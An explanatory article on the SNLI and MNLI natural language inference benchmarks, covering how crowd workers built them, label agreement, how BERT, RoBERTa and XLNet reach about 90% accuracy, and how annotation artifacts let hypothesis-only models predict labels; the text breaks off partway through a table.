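# Natural language inference benchmarks: what SNLI and MNLI measure and how their training data shapes generalisation

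## The inference task and how SNLI and MNLI were built

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of taking one text (the premise) as given and deciding whether it implies a second text (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Earlier researchers mostly called the task recognising textual entailment; the name NLI became common after Bill MacCartney's 2009 dissertation. Researchers use the task to test language understanding, because a system that can tell what follows from a sentence must have captured much of its meaning.

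The two most widely used corpora for the task, both in English, are the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), released in 2015, and the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), released in 2017. Together they contain about a million labelled sentence pairs. Models trained on these pairs now label about nine in ten new pairs from the same corpora correctly, but they do much worse on many inference tests built in other ways. How the pairs were created is directly relevant to this gap.

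Every pair carries one of three labels. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained them to the people who wrote SNLI with a single premise, "Two dogs are running through a field", and one hypothesis for each label:

- Entailment, where the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral, where the hypothesis might be true: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
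- Contradiction, where the hypothesis is definitely false: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The entailment holds in only one direction. If two dogs are running outdoors, there are animals outdoors, but animals outdoors need not be dogs or be running.

### What counts as entailment

The usual definition comes from the Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2005 under PASCAL, a European research network. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini set out the first one in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). In the wording that later became standard, a text entails a hypothesis if a human reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The US standards institute repeated this wording in NIST's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011). The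 organisers of the first challenge accepted inferences that were very probable but not certain. For example, one text mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The correct answer is "true", although he could in theory have survived into 1994.

Logical entailment differs from textual entailment. A premise logically entails a hypothesis if no possible situation makes the premise true and the hypothesis false. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) collects cases in which one relation holds without the other. A reader who learns that there are Algerians in Paris will infer that there are Algerians in France, although logic alone does not establish that Paris is in France. A reader who learns that most of the passengers survived a crash will infer that some died, although "most"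 is strictly compatible with "all". Conversely, a self-contradictory premise logically entails every sentence, including that El Paso is the capital of Texas, and a set of axioms logically entails a theorem whose proof takes a hundred steps, but no ordinary reader would draw either conclusion. The proof also shows that textual entailment is not transitive, because each step may follow obviously from the one before it while the last does not follow obviously from the first.

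Korman and colleagues proposed a correction to the standard definition. People overlook many inferences that nobody would dispute. For example, someone who reads that Charles is enjoying a relaxing bath does not normally conclude that he has no morbid fear of bathing. Korman and colleagues therefore based their definition on what a reader would be *justified* in inferring. They also dropped the words about likelihood, because a man who enters a million-ticket raffle has most likely lost, but his entering does not entail his losing.

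The instructions for SNLI and MNLI are fairly strict, using the word "definitely" for both entailment and contradiction, but they also tell workers to use what they know about the world. The resulting labels record the judgement of ordinary readers with ordinary knowledge. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes this kind of entailment as semantic and not strictly logical: "Tom is thin" rules out "Tom is overweight" because of what the two adjectives mean, not because of the form of the sentences. A disputed label can therefore be settled only by how people label the pair, not by calculation.

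### Why the field wanted larger corpora

The first RTE challenge had 567 development pairs and 800 test pairs, each labelled true or false. The organisers discarded roughly a fifth of the original pairs because two annotators disagreed about them, and removed another 13% after a further review. Competing systems got between 50% and 60% of the test pairs right, while guessing would get 50%. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (Storks, Gao and Chai, 2019) reports that each of the first five challenges had around 1,000 examples, and that the fourth and fifth added contradiction as a separate answer.

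Data sets of this size suited systems with hand-written rules and dictionaries, but neural networks, which learn everything from examples, needed far more. When Bowman and colleagues tried to adapt a neural network to the third challenge, with its 800 training pairs, none of the versions of training they tried gave competitive results. The largest hand-checked alternative at the time, a corpus called SICK, had 4,500 training pairs, and its partly automatic construction had introduced spurious patterns.

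### How workers wrote the pairs

SNLI solved the problem of size by having people write the hypotheses to order. The procedure had four steps.

1. The researchers took a premise from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions that crowd workers had earlier written for about 30,000 photographs.
2. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read the caption but did not see the photograph.
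3. The worker wrote three new captions: one that was definitely a true description of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. Each became a hypothesis, and the request it answered became its label.
4. For about a tenth of the pairs, four other workers read the premise and the hypothesis and each chose a label. With the label of the original writer, that made five votes. Any label with at least three votes became the gold label, the one that the corpus treats as correct. Pairs without such a majority stayed in the release with a dash in place of a label, and the researchers left them out of training and testing.

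About 2,500 people wrote hypotheses for SNLI, and a closed group of about 30 trusted workers relabelled pairs. The corpus has 570,152 pairs: 550,152 for training, 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing. A few thousand of the training pairs come from a pilot study that used captions from another image collection.

In step 3, SNLI workers were given a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it. In the RTE challenges, by contrast, annotators often picked texts and hypotheses from news stories or the output of existing systems. SNLI's method is cheap and keeps the three labels in balance, since every premise yields one hypothesis of each kind. The hypotheses are short, averaging 8.3 words against 14.1 for the premises. Because workers wrote to a given label, their habits in writing, say, false sentences can leave clues to the label in the hypothesis itself.

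*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) kept this procedure for MNLI but changed the premises. SNLI's captions describe visible scenes in short, plain sentences, so the corpus contains little about time, belief or possibility. Modal verbs such as "can" and "should" occur in fewer than 1% of SNLI's development pairs and in 28% of MNLI's. The best models had also come within a few points of human accuracy on SNLI, which left little room to distinguish between strong models.

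MNLI's premises came from ten genres of written and spoken American English. Five of them supply the training data, and all ten appear in the development and test data.

| Genre | Source of the premises | In training data | Instructions to writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Stories and novels, 1912–2010 | Yes | Fiction |
| Government | Reports, speeches and press releases | Yes | Non-fiction |
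| Slate | Magazine articles, 1996–2000 | Yes | Non-fiction |
| Telephone | Transcribed calls, 1990–1991 | Yes | Speech |
| Travel | Berlitz travel guides | Yes | Non-fiction |
| 9/11 | Report of the US commission on the attacks | No | 9/11 |
| Face-to-face | Transcribed conversations | No | Speech |
| Letters | Fundraising letters | No | Letters |
| OUP | Oxford University Press books on textiles and child development | No | Non-fiction |
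| Verbatim | Short pieces on language for general readers | No | Non-fiction |

A group of 387 workers on a different platform, Hybrid, wrote the hypotheses. For the non-fiction genres, their instructions asked for one sentence that is definitely correct about the situation or event in the line, one that might be correct, and one that is definitely incorrect. The other four versions of the instructions adapted this text to their genres. Because the instructions are so similar, *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) treats the three labels as having the same definitions in both corpora. MNLI has 392,702 training pairs, 20,000 development pairs and 20,000 test pairs. The development and test sets each include 2,000 pairs from each genre.

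### How far the labels agree

Four workers relabelled each development and test pair in MNLI, as in SNLI. To encourage care, Williams and colleagues labelled 1% of these pairs themselves and paid workers a $1 bonus for each label that matched theirs. Agreement rates for the two corpora are almost identical.

| | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with five identical labels | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Individual labels that match the gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% |
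| Pairs where the gold label matches the writer's label | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Pairs where the gold label differs from the writer's label | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Pairs without a majority label | 2.0% | 1.8% |

The top two rows are consistent because one dissenter among five is enough to break unanimity. The 89% also slightly overstates individual reliability, since each label is one of the votes that decide the gold label. An MNLI pair from Slate shows how reasonable people can disagree. The premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The gold label is neutral, but one worker chose entailment.

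Agreement in SNLI also varies by label. Bowman and colleagues measured it with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. It is hard to distinguish consistently between what must be true and what is merely likely, and later studies that collected 100 labels per pair found much more disagreement than five labels can show.

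These checks cover the test data far better than the training data. No MNLI training pairs were relabelled, and neither were more than half a million SNLI training pairs, so their labels come only from the person who wrote the hypothesis. If these pairs resemble the relabelled ones, the label would lack majority support in roughly seven to nine of every hundred. Models therefore learn from somewhat noisier labels than those researchers use to score them.

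### The same-event assumption

The definition of contradiction poses a harder problem than carelessness. The wording doesn't show whether the premise "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and the hypothesis "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" describe the same sinking. If they do, they contradict each other, because one boat cannot sink in two oceans. If they may describe different sinkings, both can be true, and the pair is neutral.

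Bowman and colleagues saw drawbacks both in assuming that the two sentences describe the same event and in not assuming it. Without the assumption, only broad universal claims could contradict each other, so the contradiction label would almost never apply to everyday text. Making the assumption has odd results, such as "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicting "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because no single event is both. The same uncertainty affects people and places, since "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if "the city" refers to New York.

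SNLI assumes that the premise and hypothesis describe the same scene, and the photographs make this assumption feel natural. The worker writes another caption for the same photo, so a dog in the premise is very probably the dog in the hypothesis. MNLI's sources include government reports and telephone calls, which have no photographs, and Williams and colleagues expected this to cause problems. After pilot studies and discussions with the workers, they asked for sentences about "the situation or event in the line", which worked nearly as well, judging by the agreement figures.

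Even so, some pairs remain unclear. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) describes one about the Mughal empress Nur Jahan, where the label depends on whether "Mughal Prime Minister" refers to the same man in both sentences. Her father and her husband could each have held the office at different times, which would make the pair neutral rather than a contradiction. Questions are also hard to label, because the task has no rule for when one question contradicts another.

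The assumption is harmless as long as a model is only given pairs that someone wrote to go together. In fact-checking, a program compares a claim with sentences found by a search engine, and many of those sentences have nothing to do with the claim. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built a test of 1,143 such pairs, using sentences from Wikipedia, and judged 905 of them neutral. They found that T5-large, a language model from Google, recognised 22% of the neutral pairs after training on SNLI alone and 42% after training on MNLI alone. Most of its errors were false contradictions. For example, a model in the study labelled the claim that Wales has a region rich in coal as contradicted by a sentence about rare-earth deposits in an unnamed place.

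These percentages overstate how often a model would fail on ordinary search results, because Chen and colleagues chose only pairs that another NLI model had already labelled as entailment or contradiction. They also found more direct evidence that the training data are partly responsible for the failures. From a mixture of five corpora, they removed the entailment and contradiction pairs whose two sentences shared few words, reasoning that many of those labels were justified only by assuming that both sentences described the same event. The share of neutral pairs that the model recognised rose from 54% to 69%, though some of the gain may have come from rebalancing the labels after the removal.

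### Matched and mismatched test sets

The meaning of a test score depends on where the test pairs come from. In-distribution test examples are new, but people made them in the same way as the training examples. Out-of-distribution examples were made in a different way or come from a different source. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) describes in-distribution test data as coming from the same probability distribution, P₀, as the training data, and out-of-distribution data as coming from another distribution, with different inputs, different proportions of labels, or both. Machine learning has traditionally used in-distribution testing, but *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) notes frequent reports that good in-distribution results do not predict the more complex kinds of generalisation that people want from models.

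The SNLI test set and MNLI's *matched* set are both in-distribution tests. The matched set covers the five genres in MNLI's training data, and the *mismatched* set covers the other five. Williams and colleagues designed the mismatched set to test whether a model can handle unfamiliar kinds of text, and it is out-of-distribution by the definition above. Its difficulty depends on how it differs from the matched set.

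It helps to write out the probability of a pair in the order in which the pair came about. For a premise *p*, a label *y* and a hypothesis *h*,

P(*p*, *y*, *h*) = P(*p*) × P(*y*) × P(*h* | *p*, *y*).

Researchers pick a premise, the procedure assigns each label a probability of one third, and a worker writes a hypothesis to suit both the premise and the label. The mismatched set changes the premises, with fundraising letters and the 9/11 report replacing travel guides and magazine articles, but keeps the same label probabilities. The way workers write a hypothesis for a given premise and label changes only as much as the new subject matter requires. The same group of workers wrote for all ten genres, with the same three requests, and three of the five mismatched genres (face-to-face, OUP and Verbatim) used instructions that also served a training genre. A model that has learned the workers'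 habits instead of the meaning of the sentences can therefore rely on those habits in the mismatched set with little loss of accuracy.

Early results fit this account. The strongest model that Williams and colleagues trained on MNLI, a neural network called ESIM that compares the two sentences word by word, scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched set. Their two simpler models also showed almost no difference. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition in which no entry from the five teams lost more than one point on the mismatched set. The organisers were surprised, and suggested that the systems had learned representations of meaning that did not depend much on the type of text. A mild test would also produce equal accuracy, so the scores cannot separate the two explanations. Williams and colleagues expected a gap to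 open once models fitted the training genres more closely. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021), a more accurate model trained only on pairs from Slate, a hard genre, scored 82.5% on new Slate pairs and between 84% and 88% on the unseen genres of fiction, government, telephone and travel.

A large enough change of source can still reduce accuracy. ESIM scored 86.7% on SNLI's test set after training on SNLI, but 60.7% after training on MNLI, although the two corpora were built by nearly the same procedure. Image captions are evidently further from MNLI's ten genres than those genres are from one another, and the SNLI workers had a photograph in mind. Accuracy fell further when the procedure changed as well. Bowman and colleagues trained a neural network on SNLI and tested it on SICK, in which some sentences were generated automatically and the labelling task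 was presented differently. The network scored 77.6% on SNLI but 46.7% on SICK, where it labelled more of the neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral.

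## How RoBERTa and XLNet reach about 90% on MNLI

In 2017 ESIM labelled about 72% of MNLI's test pairs correctly. Two years later RoBERTa, from Facebook, and XLNet, from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, reached about 90% after training on the same 392,702 labelled pairs. Both models are transformers, neural networks that take in a whole text at once. Most of the improvement came from *pretraining*, in which their developers trained them to predict missing words in a large amount of unlabelled text. The developers then *fine-tuned* the models by continuing the training on labelled examples of one task.

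RoBERTa and XLNet both build on BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. They use BERT's fine-tuning procedure (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) with minor changes.

### From two sentences to one label

In one MNLI pair from the fiction genre, the premise is "He turned and saw Jon sleeping in his half-tent", the hypothesis is "He saw Jon was asleep", and the gold label is entailment.

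A program first splits both sentences into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (30,000 entries for BERT). It joins them into one sequence consisting of a start marker, the premise, a separator, the hypothesis and a closing separator. The model then represents each token as a vector, a list of 768 numbers in BERT-base and 1,024 in the larger BERT-large. In BERT this vector is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token, one for its position and one for the sentence it belongs to.

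The sequence then passes through 12 layers in BERT-base or 24 in BERT-large. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens. For each token *i* the layer computes a query vector *q*ᵢ, a key vector *k*ᵢ and a value vector *v*ᵢ. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*),

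where *d* is the length of the query vector, and the output for token *i* is the weighted sum Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ. Suppose that for "asleep" the scaled products are 2 for "sleeping", 1 for the premise's "Jon" and 0 for "half-tent", and ignore the other tokens. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the new vector for "asleep" draws mostly on "sleeping". Because the two sentences form one sequence, every token in the hypothesis can draw on every token in the premise, and the reverse.

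After the last layer, the classifier uses only the vector at the start marker, which Devlin and colleagues call *C*. The start marker has no meaning of its own, so its vector can hold whatever the layers have gathered from both sentences. The classifier is a table of weights *W* with one row per label. Multiplying *C* by each row gives three scores, *z* = *CW*ᵀ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

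*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

Here is the calculation with invented numbers, for a *C* that has only three entries, (1, −1, 2).

| Label | Row of *W* | Score *z* | exp(*z*) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | (0.5, 0.1, 0.8) | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.705 |
| Neutral | (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.259 |
| Contradiction | (−0.5, 0.1, −0.2) | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.035 |

The model's answer is the label with the highest probability, here entailment. During training, a number called the cross-entropy loss measures how bad the answer was. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the gold label:

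*L* = −log *p*(gold label).

In the example, the loss is −log 0.705 = 0.35. If the gold label had been contradiction, the loss would have been 3.35. The rate at which the loss changes with each score is that label's probability, with 1 subtracted for the gold label: −0.295 for entailment, 0.259 for neutral and 0.035 for contradiction. The training program therefore raises the entailment score and lowers the other two by slightly adjusting *W* and every other weight in the network.

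For BERT-large, *W* has 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 new weights. The other 340 million come from pretraining. Devlin and colleagues went through the labelled pairs three times in batches of 32, which takes about 37,000 weight updates on MNLI. They report that, starting from the pretrained model, each of their fine-tuning results can be reproduced within an hour on one of Google's specialised processors. Pretraining BERT-large took four days on 64 of these processors.

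### BERT and RoBERTa: filling in hidden words

BERT learned from about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. For each stretch of text, the training program chose 15% of the tokens at random and hid most of them, and the model had to predict the originals from the words on both sides. If *x̂* is the altered text and *m*ₜ is 1 for the chosen tokens and 0 for the rest, training maximises

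Σₜ *m*ₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x̂*).

Suppose the text is "my dog is hairy" and the program chooses "hairy". It replaces the word with a mask symbol 80% of the time and with a random word such as "apple" 10% of the time, and leaves it unchanged the other 10%. Devlin and colleagues used this mixture because the mask symbol never appears during fine-tuning, so always using it in pre-training could have left the model poorly prepared. The mixture made almost no difference on MNLI, where accuracy was 84.2% with it and 84.3% when the program always used the mask.

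Predicting words from the context on both sides worked better than predicting them only from the words to their left, as OpenAI's earlier transformer, GPT, did. When Devlin and colleagues trained a model of BERT-base's size to predict from left to right, it scored 82.1% on MNLI, against 83.9% for the equivalent model trained to predict hidden words from both sides.

BERT had a second pretraining task, next-sentence prediction, in which it received two stretches of text and had to decide whether the second followed the first in the original or came from elsewhere in the corpus. For example, "The man went to the store" might be paired with "he bought a gallon of milk" or "penguins are flightless birds". This task looks like good preparation for comparing a premise with a hypothesis, and removing it lowered BERT-base's MNLI accuracy by half a point.

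In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept BERT's design and its hidden-word objective, and examined how it had been trained. Unlike BERT's developers, they found that the model did better without next-sentence prediction. Dropping the task and using inputs of continuous text raised a BERT-base model's MNLI score from 84.0% to 84.7%. They suggest that the earlier BERT experiment may have dropped the task but kept the paired inputs designed for it. They also chose new words to hide each time the model saw a text, whereas BERT had reused a fixed set of masks. This scored 84.0%, slightly below the 84.3% with fixed masks. Batches of 2,000 sequences gave 85.2%, compared with 84.7% for batches of 256 and 84.6% for batches of 8,000.

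None of these choices made much difference on its own. The larger gains came when Liu and colleagues combined them in a model the size of BERT-large, then trained it on more text and for longer.

| Model | Pretraining text | Sequences per batch | Steps | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Books and Wikipedia | 256 | 1,000,000 | 86.6% |
| RoBERTa | Books and Wikipedia | 8,000 | 100,000 | 89.0% |
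| RoBERTa | The same plus news, web pages and stories | 8,000 | 100,000 | 89.3% |
| RoBERTa | As above | 8,000 | 300,000 | 90.0% |
| RoBERTa | As above | 8,000 | 500,000 | 90.2% |

The 2.4-point gain in the second row came with more training but no new sources of text. RoBERTa processed about 800 million sequences (batch size times steps), compared with BERT's 256 million. RoBERTa's sequences were also all full-length, while BERT's were a quarter of that length for nine-tenths of its training. Ten times as much text then added 0.3 points, and five times as many steps added another 0.9. Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT had been considerably undertrained.

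### XLNet: predicting words in random order

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, changed BERT's training objective. They pointed out that BERT predicts each hidden word separately. If "New" and "York" are both hidden in "New York is a city", BERT predicts "York" from "is a city" alone, so it learns nothing from this example about how "York" depends on "New". A left-to-right model learns that dependency, but it cannot use the words to the right of the one it is predicting.

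XLNet predicts words one after another, like a left-to-right model, but in a random order. For a text of *T* tokens there are *T*! possible orders. If *z* is one of them and *z*ₜ is the position that comes *t*-th in it, training maximises the average over orders of

Σₜ log *p*(*x* at position *z*ₜ | *x* at positions *z*₁, …, *z*ₜ₋₁).

Take the four words "dogs run through fields", which have 24 possible orders, and suppose the program draws the order 3, 2, 4, 1. The sum is then

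log *p*(through) + log *p*(run | through) + log *p*(fields | through, run) + log *p*(dogs | through, run, fields).

Here the model predicts "dogs" from the three words to its right. In the order 1, 2, 3, 4, it would predict "fields" from the three words to its left. Over many random orders, the model learns to predict each word from context on both sides, and the objective needs no mask symbol.

Only the order of prediction changes; the words keep their places in the sentence, and the model is always given the position it has to fill. During pretraining, XLNet computes two vectors for a target position, one that includes the word there and one that includes its position but not the word, and predicts the word from the second. Fine-tuning needs only the first. Words early in an order have little context and are hard to predict, so Yang and colleagues trained the largest XLNet to predict only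 about the last sixth of the words in each order.

When trained on the same text as BERT with the same settings, XLNet scored 88.4% on MNLI, against 87.3% for the best of three versions of BERT. Part of that advantage comes from the network, which uses features of a design called Transformer-XL, such as a memory of the preceding text. In models of BERT-base's size, switching to this network while keeping the hidden-word objective raised matched accuracy from 84.3% to 84.9%. Switching to the random-order objective as well raised it to between 85.6% and 85.8%, so the objective seems to add about one point. The full XLNet, trained on about ten times as much text as BERT, scored 90.8%.

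RoBERTa and XLNet thus reached about 90% with different objectives but similarly large increases in text and training. Aßenmacher and Heumann (2020) caution in *On the Comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* that nobody can fully separate the contributions of design, text and computing power, because successive models changed all three at once. For example, RoBERTa and XLNet each added sources of text that the other did not use.

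### MNLI scores from 2017 to 2025

From 2018 researchers mostly reported MNLI scores as part of the General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), a benchmark of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing data sets. Four of the tasks are forms of inference, and the others cover grammar, sentiment and similarity of meaning. Developers upload their model's answers to a website, which scores them against labels that are not public for MNLI and several other tasks. The website ranks models by their average score over the nine tasks. MNLI has the largest training set of the nine, and *DeBERTa* (2020) describes it as the task researchers most often use to track the progress of pretrained models.

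The scores below are for single models. Those marked "dev" come from the development set. Developers can score their own models on this set and use the results to choose settings, so the dev scores may be slightly inflated.

| Year | Model | Matched | Mismatched | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Always the commonest label | 36.5% | 35.6% | Williams and colleagues |
| 2017 | Sum of word vectors | 64.8% | 64.5% | Williams and colleagues |
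| 2017 | ESIM | 72.3% | 72.1% | Williams and colleagues |
| 2017 | Best single sentence encoder | 74.5% | 73.5% | Nangia and colleagues |
| 2018 | GPT | 82.1% | 81.4% | Devlin and colleagues |
| 2018 | BERT-base | 84.6% | 83.4% | Devlin and colleagues |
| 2018 | BERT-large | 86.7% | 85.9% | Devlin and colleagues |
| 2019 | RoBERTa (dev) | 90.2% | 90.2% | Liu and colleagues |
| 2019 | XLNet (dev) | 90.8% | 90.8% | Yang and colleagues |

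On the hidden test labels, ensembles of RoBERTa models scored 90.8% on the matched set and 90.2% on the mismatched set, and an XLNet ensemble scored 90.9% on both. Even at about 90% accuracy, the gap that Williams and colleagues had expected between the two test sets had not appeared.

The sentence encoder in the table came from the 2017 competition that Nangia and colleagues organised. The rules required systems to encode each sentence as a single vector without using the other sentence. The winner still beat ESIM, which compares the sentences word by word, so attention across the two sentences probably explains little of the later rise by itself.

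In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated how well people do on MNLI. They gave crowd workers brief instructions and 20 practice pairs with answers, then had five workers label each of 500 random test pairs. The majority answer matched the gold label for 92.0% of matched pairs and 92.8% of mismatched ones. Nangia and Bowman call the estimate conservative because workers with more practice might do better.

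The gap of one or two points between this figure and the best 2019 models is too small to interpret, because a sample of 500 pairs leaves a margin of error of at least 2.4 points either way. The estimate also reflects the combined vote of five people. When the corpus was built, an individual worker's label matched MNLI's gold label 88.7% of the time, slightly less often than RoBERTa's did. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that human baselines for SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, are also unreliable. Some of those baselines rest on only 100 examples per task.

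When all five workers agreed, their answer was right for 98.5% of matched pairs and 99.2% of mismatched ones. BERT-large scored 96.4% and 90.8% on the same pairs, so at least some of its errors were on pairs that people found easy.

Later fine-tuned models have passed RoBERTa and XLNet by small amounts. The large version of DeBERTa, a 2020 Microsoft model that handles a word's content and its position separately in attention, reached 91.1%, according to *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026). In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) trained a family of models called Ettin on the same text in six sizes. Each size has one version pretrained to predict hidden words, like BERT, and one pretrained to predict each word from the words to its left. The BERT-like versions scored 79.5% on MNLI with 17 million weights, 91.3% with 400 million and 91.8% with a billion, the largest size.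 A bigger version of DeBERTa scored 91.7% in the same comparison. In *ModernELECTRA*, Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) cite the Ettin results as evidence that the quality of such models levels off as they grow. The best of these scores is only one point above XLNet's from 2019. Most current large language models are instead given the task as a written instruction, without fine-tuning on MNLI.

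### What pretraining supplies and what the labelled pairs supply

Nangia and Bowman also fine-tuned BERT-large on small samples of MNLI, which gives a rough measure of how much a pretrained model still has to learn from labels.

| Labelled training pairs | Matched accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 61.8% |
| 1,000 | 66.5% |
| 5,000 | 76.4% |
| 392,702 | 86.7% |

BERT-large did better with 5,000 pairs than ESIM had done with nearly eighty times as many. Pretraining must therefore have supplied much of what the task requires, presumably including which words have similar meanings and how the parts of a sentence relate. Many systems from 2017 started from pretrained word vectors, but these helped less because each word had the same vector in every context and the rest of the network learned only from labelled pairs. In BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, pretraining sets the weights of every layer.

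The model has to learn the conventions behind the three labels from the labelled pairs, because pretraining does not teach them, whereas Nangia and Bowman's workers could read them in the instructions. Predicting hidden words, or words in random order, does not teach a model where "might be true" ends and "definitely true" begins, or that two sentences about a sinking boat should refer to the same boat. Next-sentence prediction does not teach these things either, since a sentence can follow another without being implied by it.

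Adding the last 388,000 pairs in the table raised accuracy by about ten points. Some of that gain probably reflects a better grasp of the conventions and of difficult inferences. Some may reflect regularities in how MNLI's workers wrote hypotheses for each label. A model can also learn these regularities more accurately from more examples, and they too help it label new MNLI pairs correctly.

### Why any predictive feature lowers the loss

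Over a training set of *N* pairs, fine-tuning minimises the average loss

−(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *premise*ᵢ, *hypothesis*ᵢ),

where *y*ᵢ is the label of pair *i*. The formula depends only on the probability of the correct label. It contains no term for how the model arrived at that probability, so a feature of the text lowers the loss if it helps to predict the label, whether or not it has anything to do with what follows from the premise.

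Suppose that 60% of the training hypotheses containing a certain word are contradictions, 20% are neutral and 20% are entailments. A model that has learned nothing gives each label a probability of one third, so its loss is log 3, or 1.10. For pairs with that word, the average adjustment raises the contradiction score in proportion to 0.60 − 0.33 = 0.27 and lowers each of the others in proportion to 0.13. If the model uses no other information, the adjustments cancel out once its probabilities reach 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Its average loss is then 0.95, an improvement made without using the premise. A rule like this, which predicts the label for most of the training examples it applies to but is not a valid rule of inference, is called a *shortcut*.

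Valid inference can bring the loss much lower than shortcuts can, close to zero on clear pairs, so training also favours features that support it. But these features compete with shortcuts, because the size of each adjustment depends on how far the gold label's probability is from 1. If a combination of shortcuts already gives the right label a probability of 0.95, training on the pair adjusts that label's score only in proportion to 0.05, and contributes little towards learning the inference that would justify the answer. A network can also detect a single word more easily than it can compare two sentences, so it probably learns many shortcuts earlier.

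The test sets do not correct for this, because the workers' writing habits also appear in the matched and mismatched sets, where a model that relies on these habits scores higher. Wang and colleagues were already concerned about such patterns in crowdsourced data when they released GLUE, and they checked that the hypotheses in their small hand-written test set did not reveal the labels on their own.

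## Predicting the label without reading the premise

The label of a hypothesis depends on its premise. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) illustrates this with the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool", which follows from "Two boys are swimming in the pool", contradicts "Two women are swimming in the pool", and is neutral given "Two girls are playing basketball". Researchers check whether this holds in a given dataset by training a *hypothesis-only model* on hypotheses and labels, without the premises, and testing it on new hypotheses. If the hypotheses hold no clues to their labels, the model can do no better than always giving the most common label, which is right for about 35% of pairs in SNLI and MNLI.

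In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used fastText to predict the label without the premise. FastText is an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words.

| Test set | Always the commonest label | fastText on hypotheses alone |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
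| MNLI matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MNLI mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

Two other simple classifiers gave similar results. Accuracy on MNLI fell by less than two points in genres the classifier had never seen, which suggests that most of the clues come from how workers wrote rather than what they wrote about. Larger networks find more of these clues. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues reached 61.7% on MNLI hypotheses alone with a version of Google's T5 (*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, 2023).

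Gururangan and colleagues call such clues *annotation artifacts*, meaning patterns that the data collection method leaves in the text and that reveal the label.

### Words and sentence lengths that predict the label

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues used *pointwise mutual information* (PMI). It compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

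PMI(word, label) = log [ *p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) × *p*(label)) ].

PMI is 0 if the word and the label are unrelated, and positive if the label is more common among hypotheses containing the word than among all hypotheses. For example, if a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but half of those containing a certain word are, the PMI between that word and the contradiction label is log(0.500/0.333) = 0.41.

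A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, would get the highest possible PMI, log 3 = 1.10, on almost no evidence. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. Contradictions then account for 101 of the rare word's 301 counted occurrences, and its PMI drops below 0.01.

The words with high PMI fit a few simple methods of writing a hypothesis for a given label. A poster by Gururangan and colleagues illustrates these methods with pairs from SNLI.

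| Label | Typical words | What the worker did | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, at least | Made the description more general | "Some men and boys are playing frisbee in a grassy area." | "People play frisbee outdoors." |
| Neutral | tall, sad, favorite, first, because | Added a plausible detail or reason | "A middle-aged man works under the engine of a train on rail tracks." | "A man is doing work on a black Amtrack train." |
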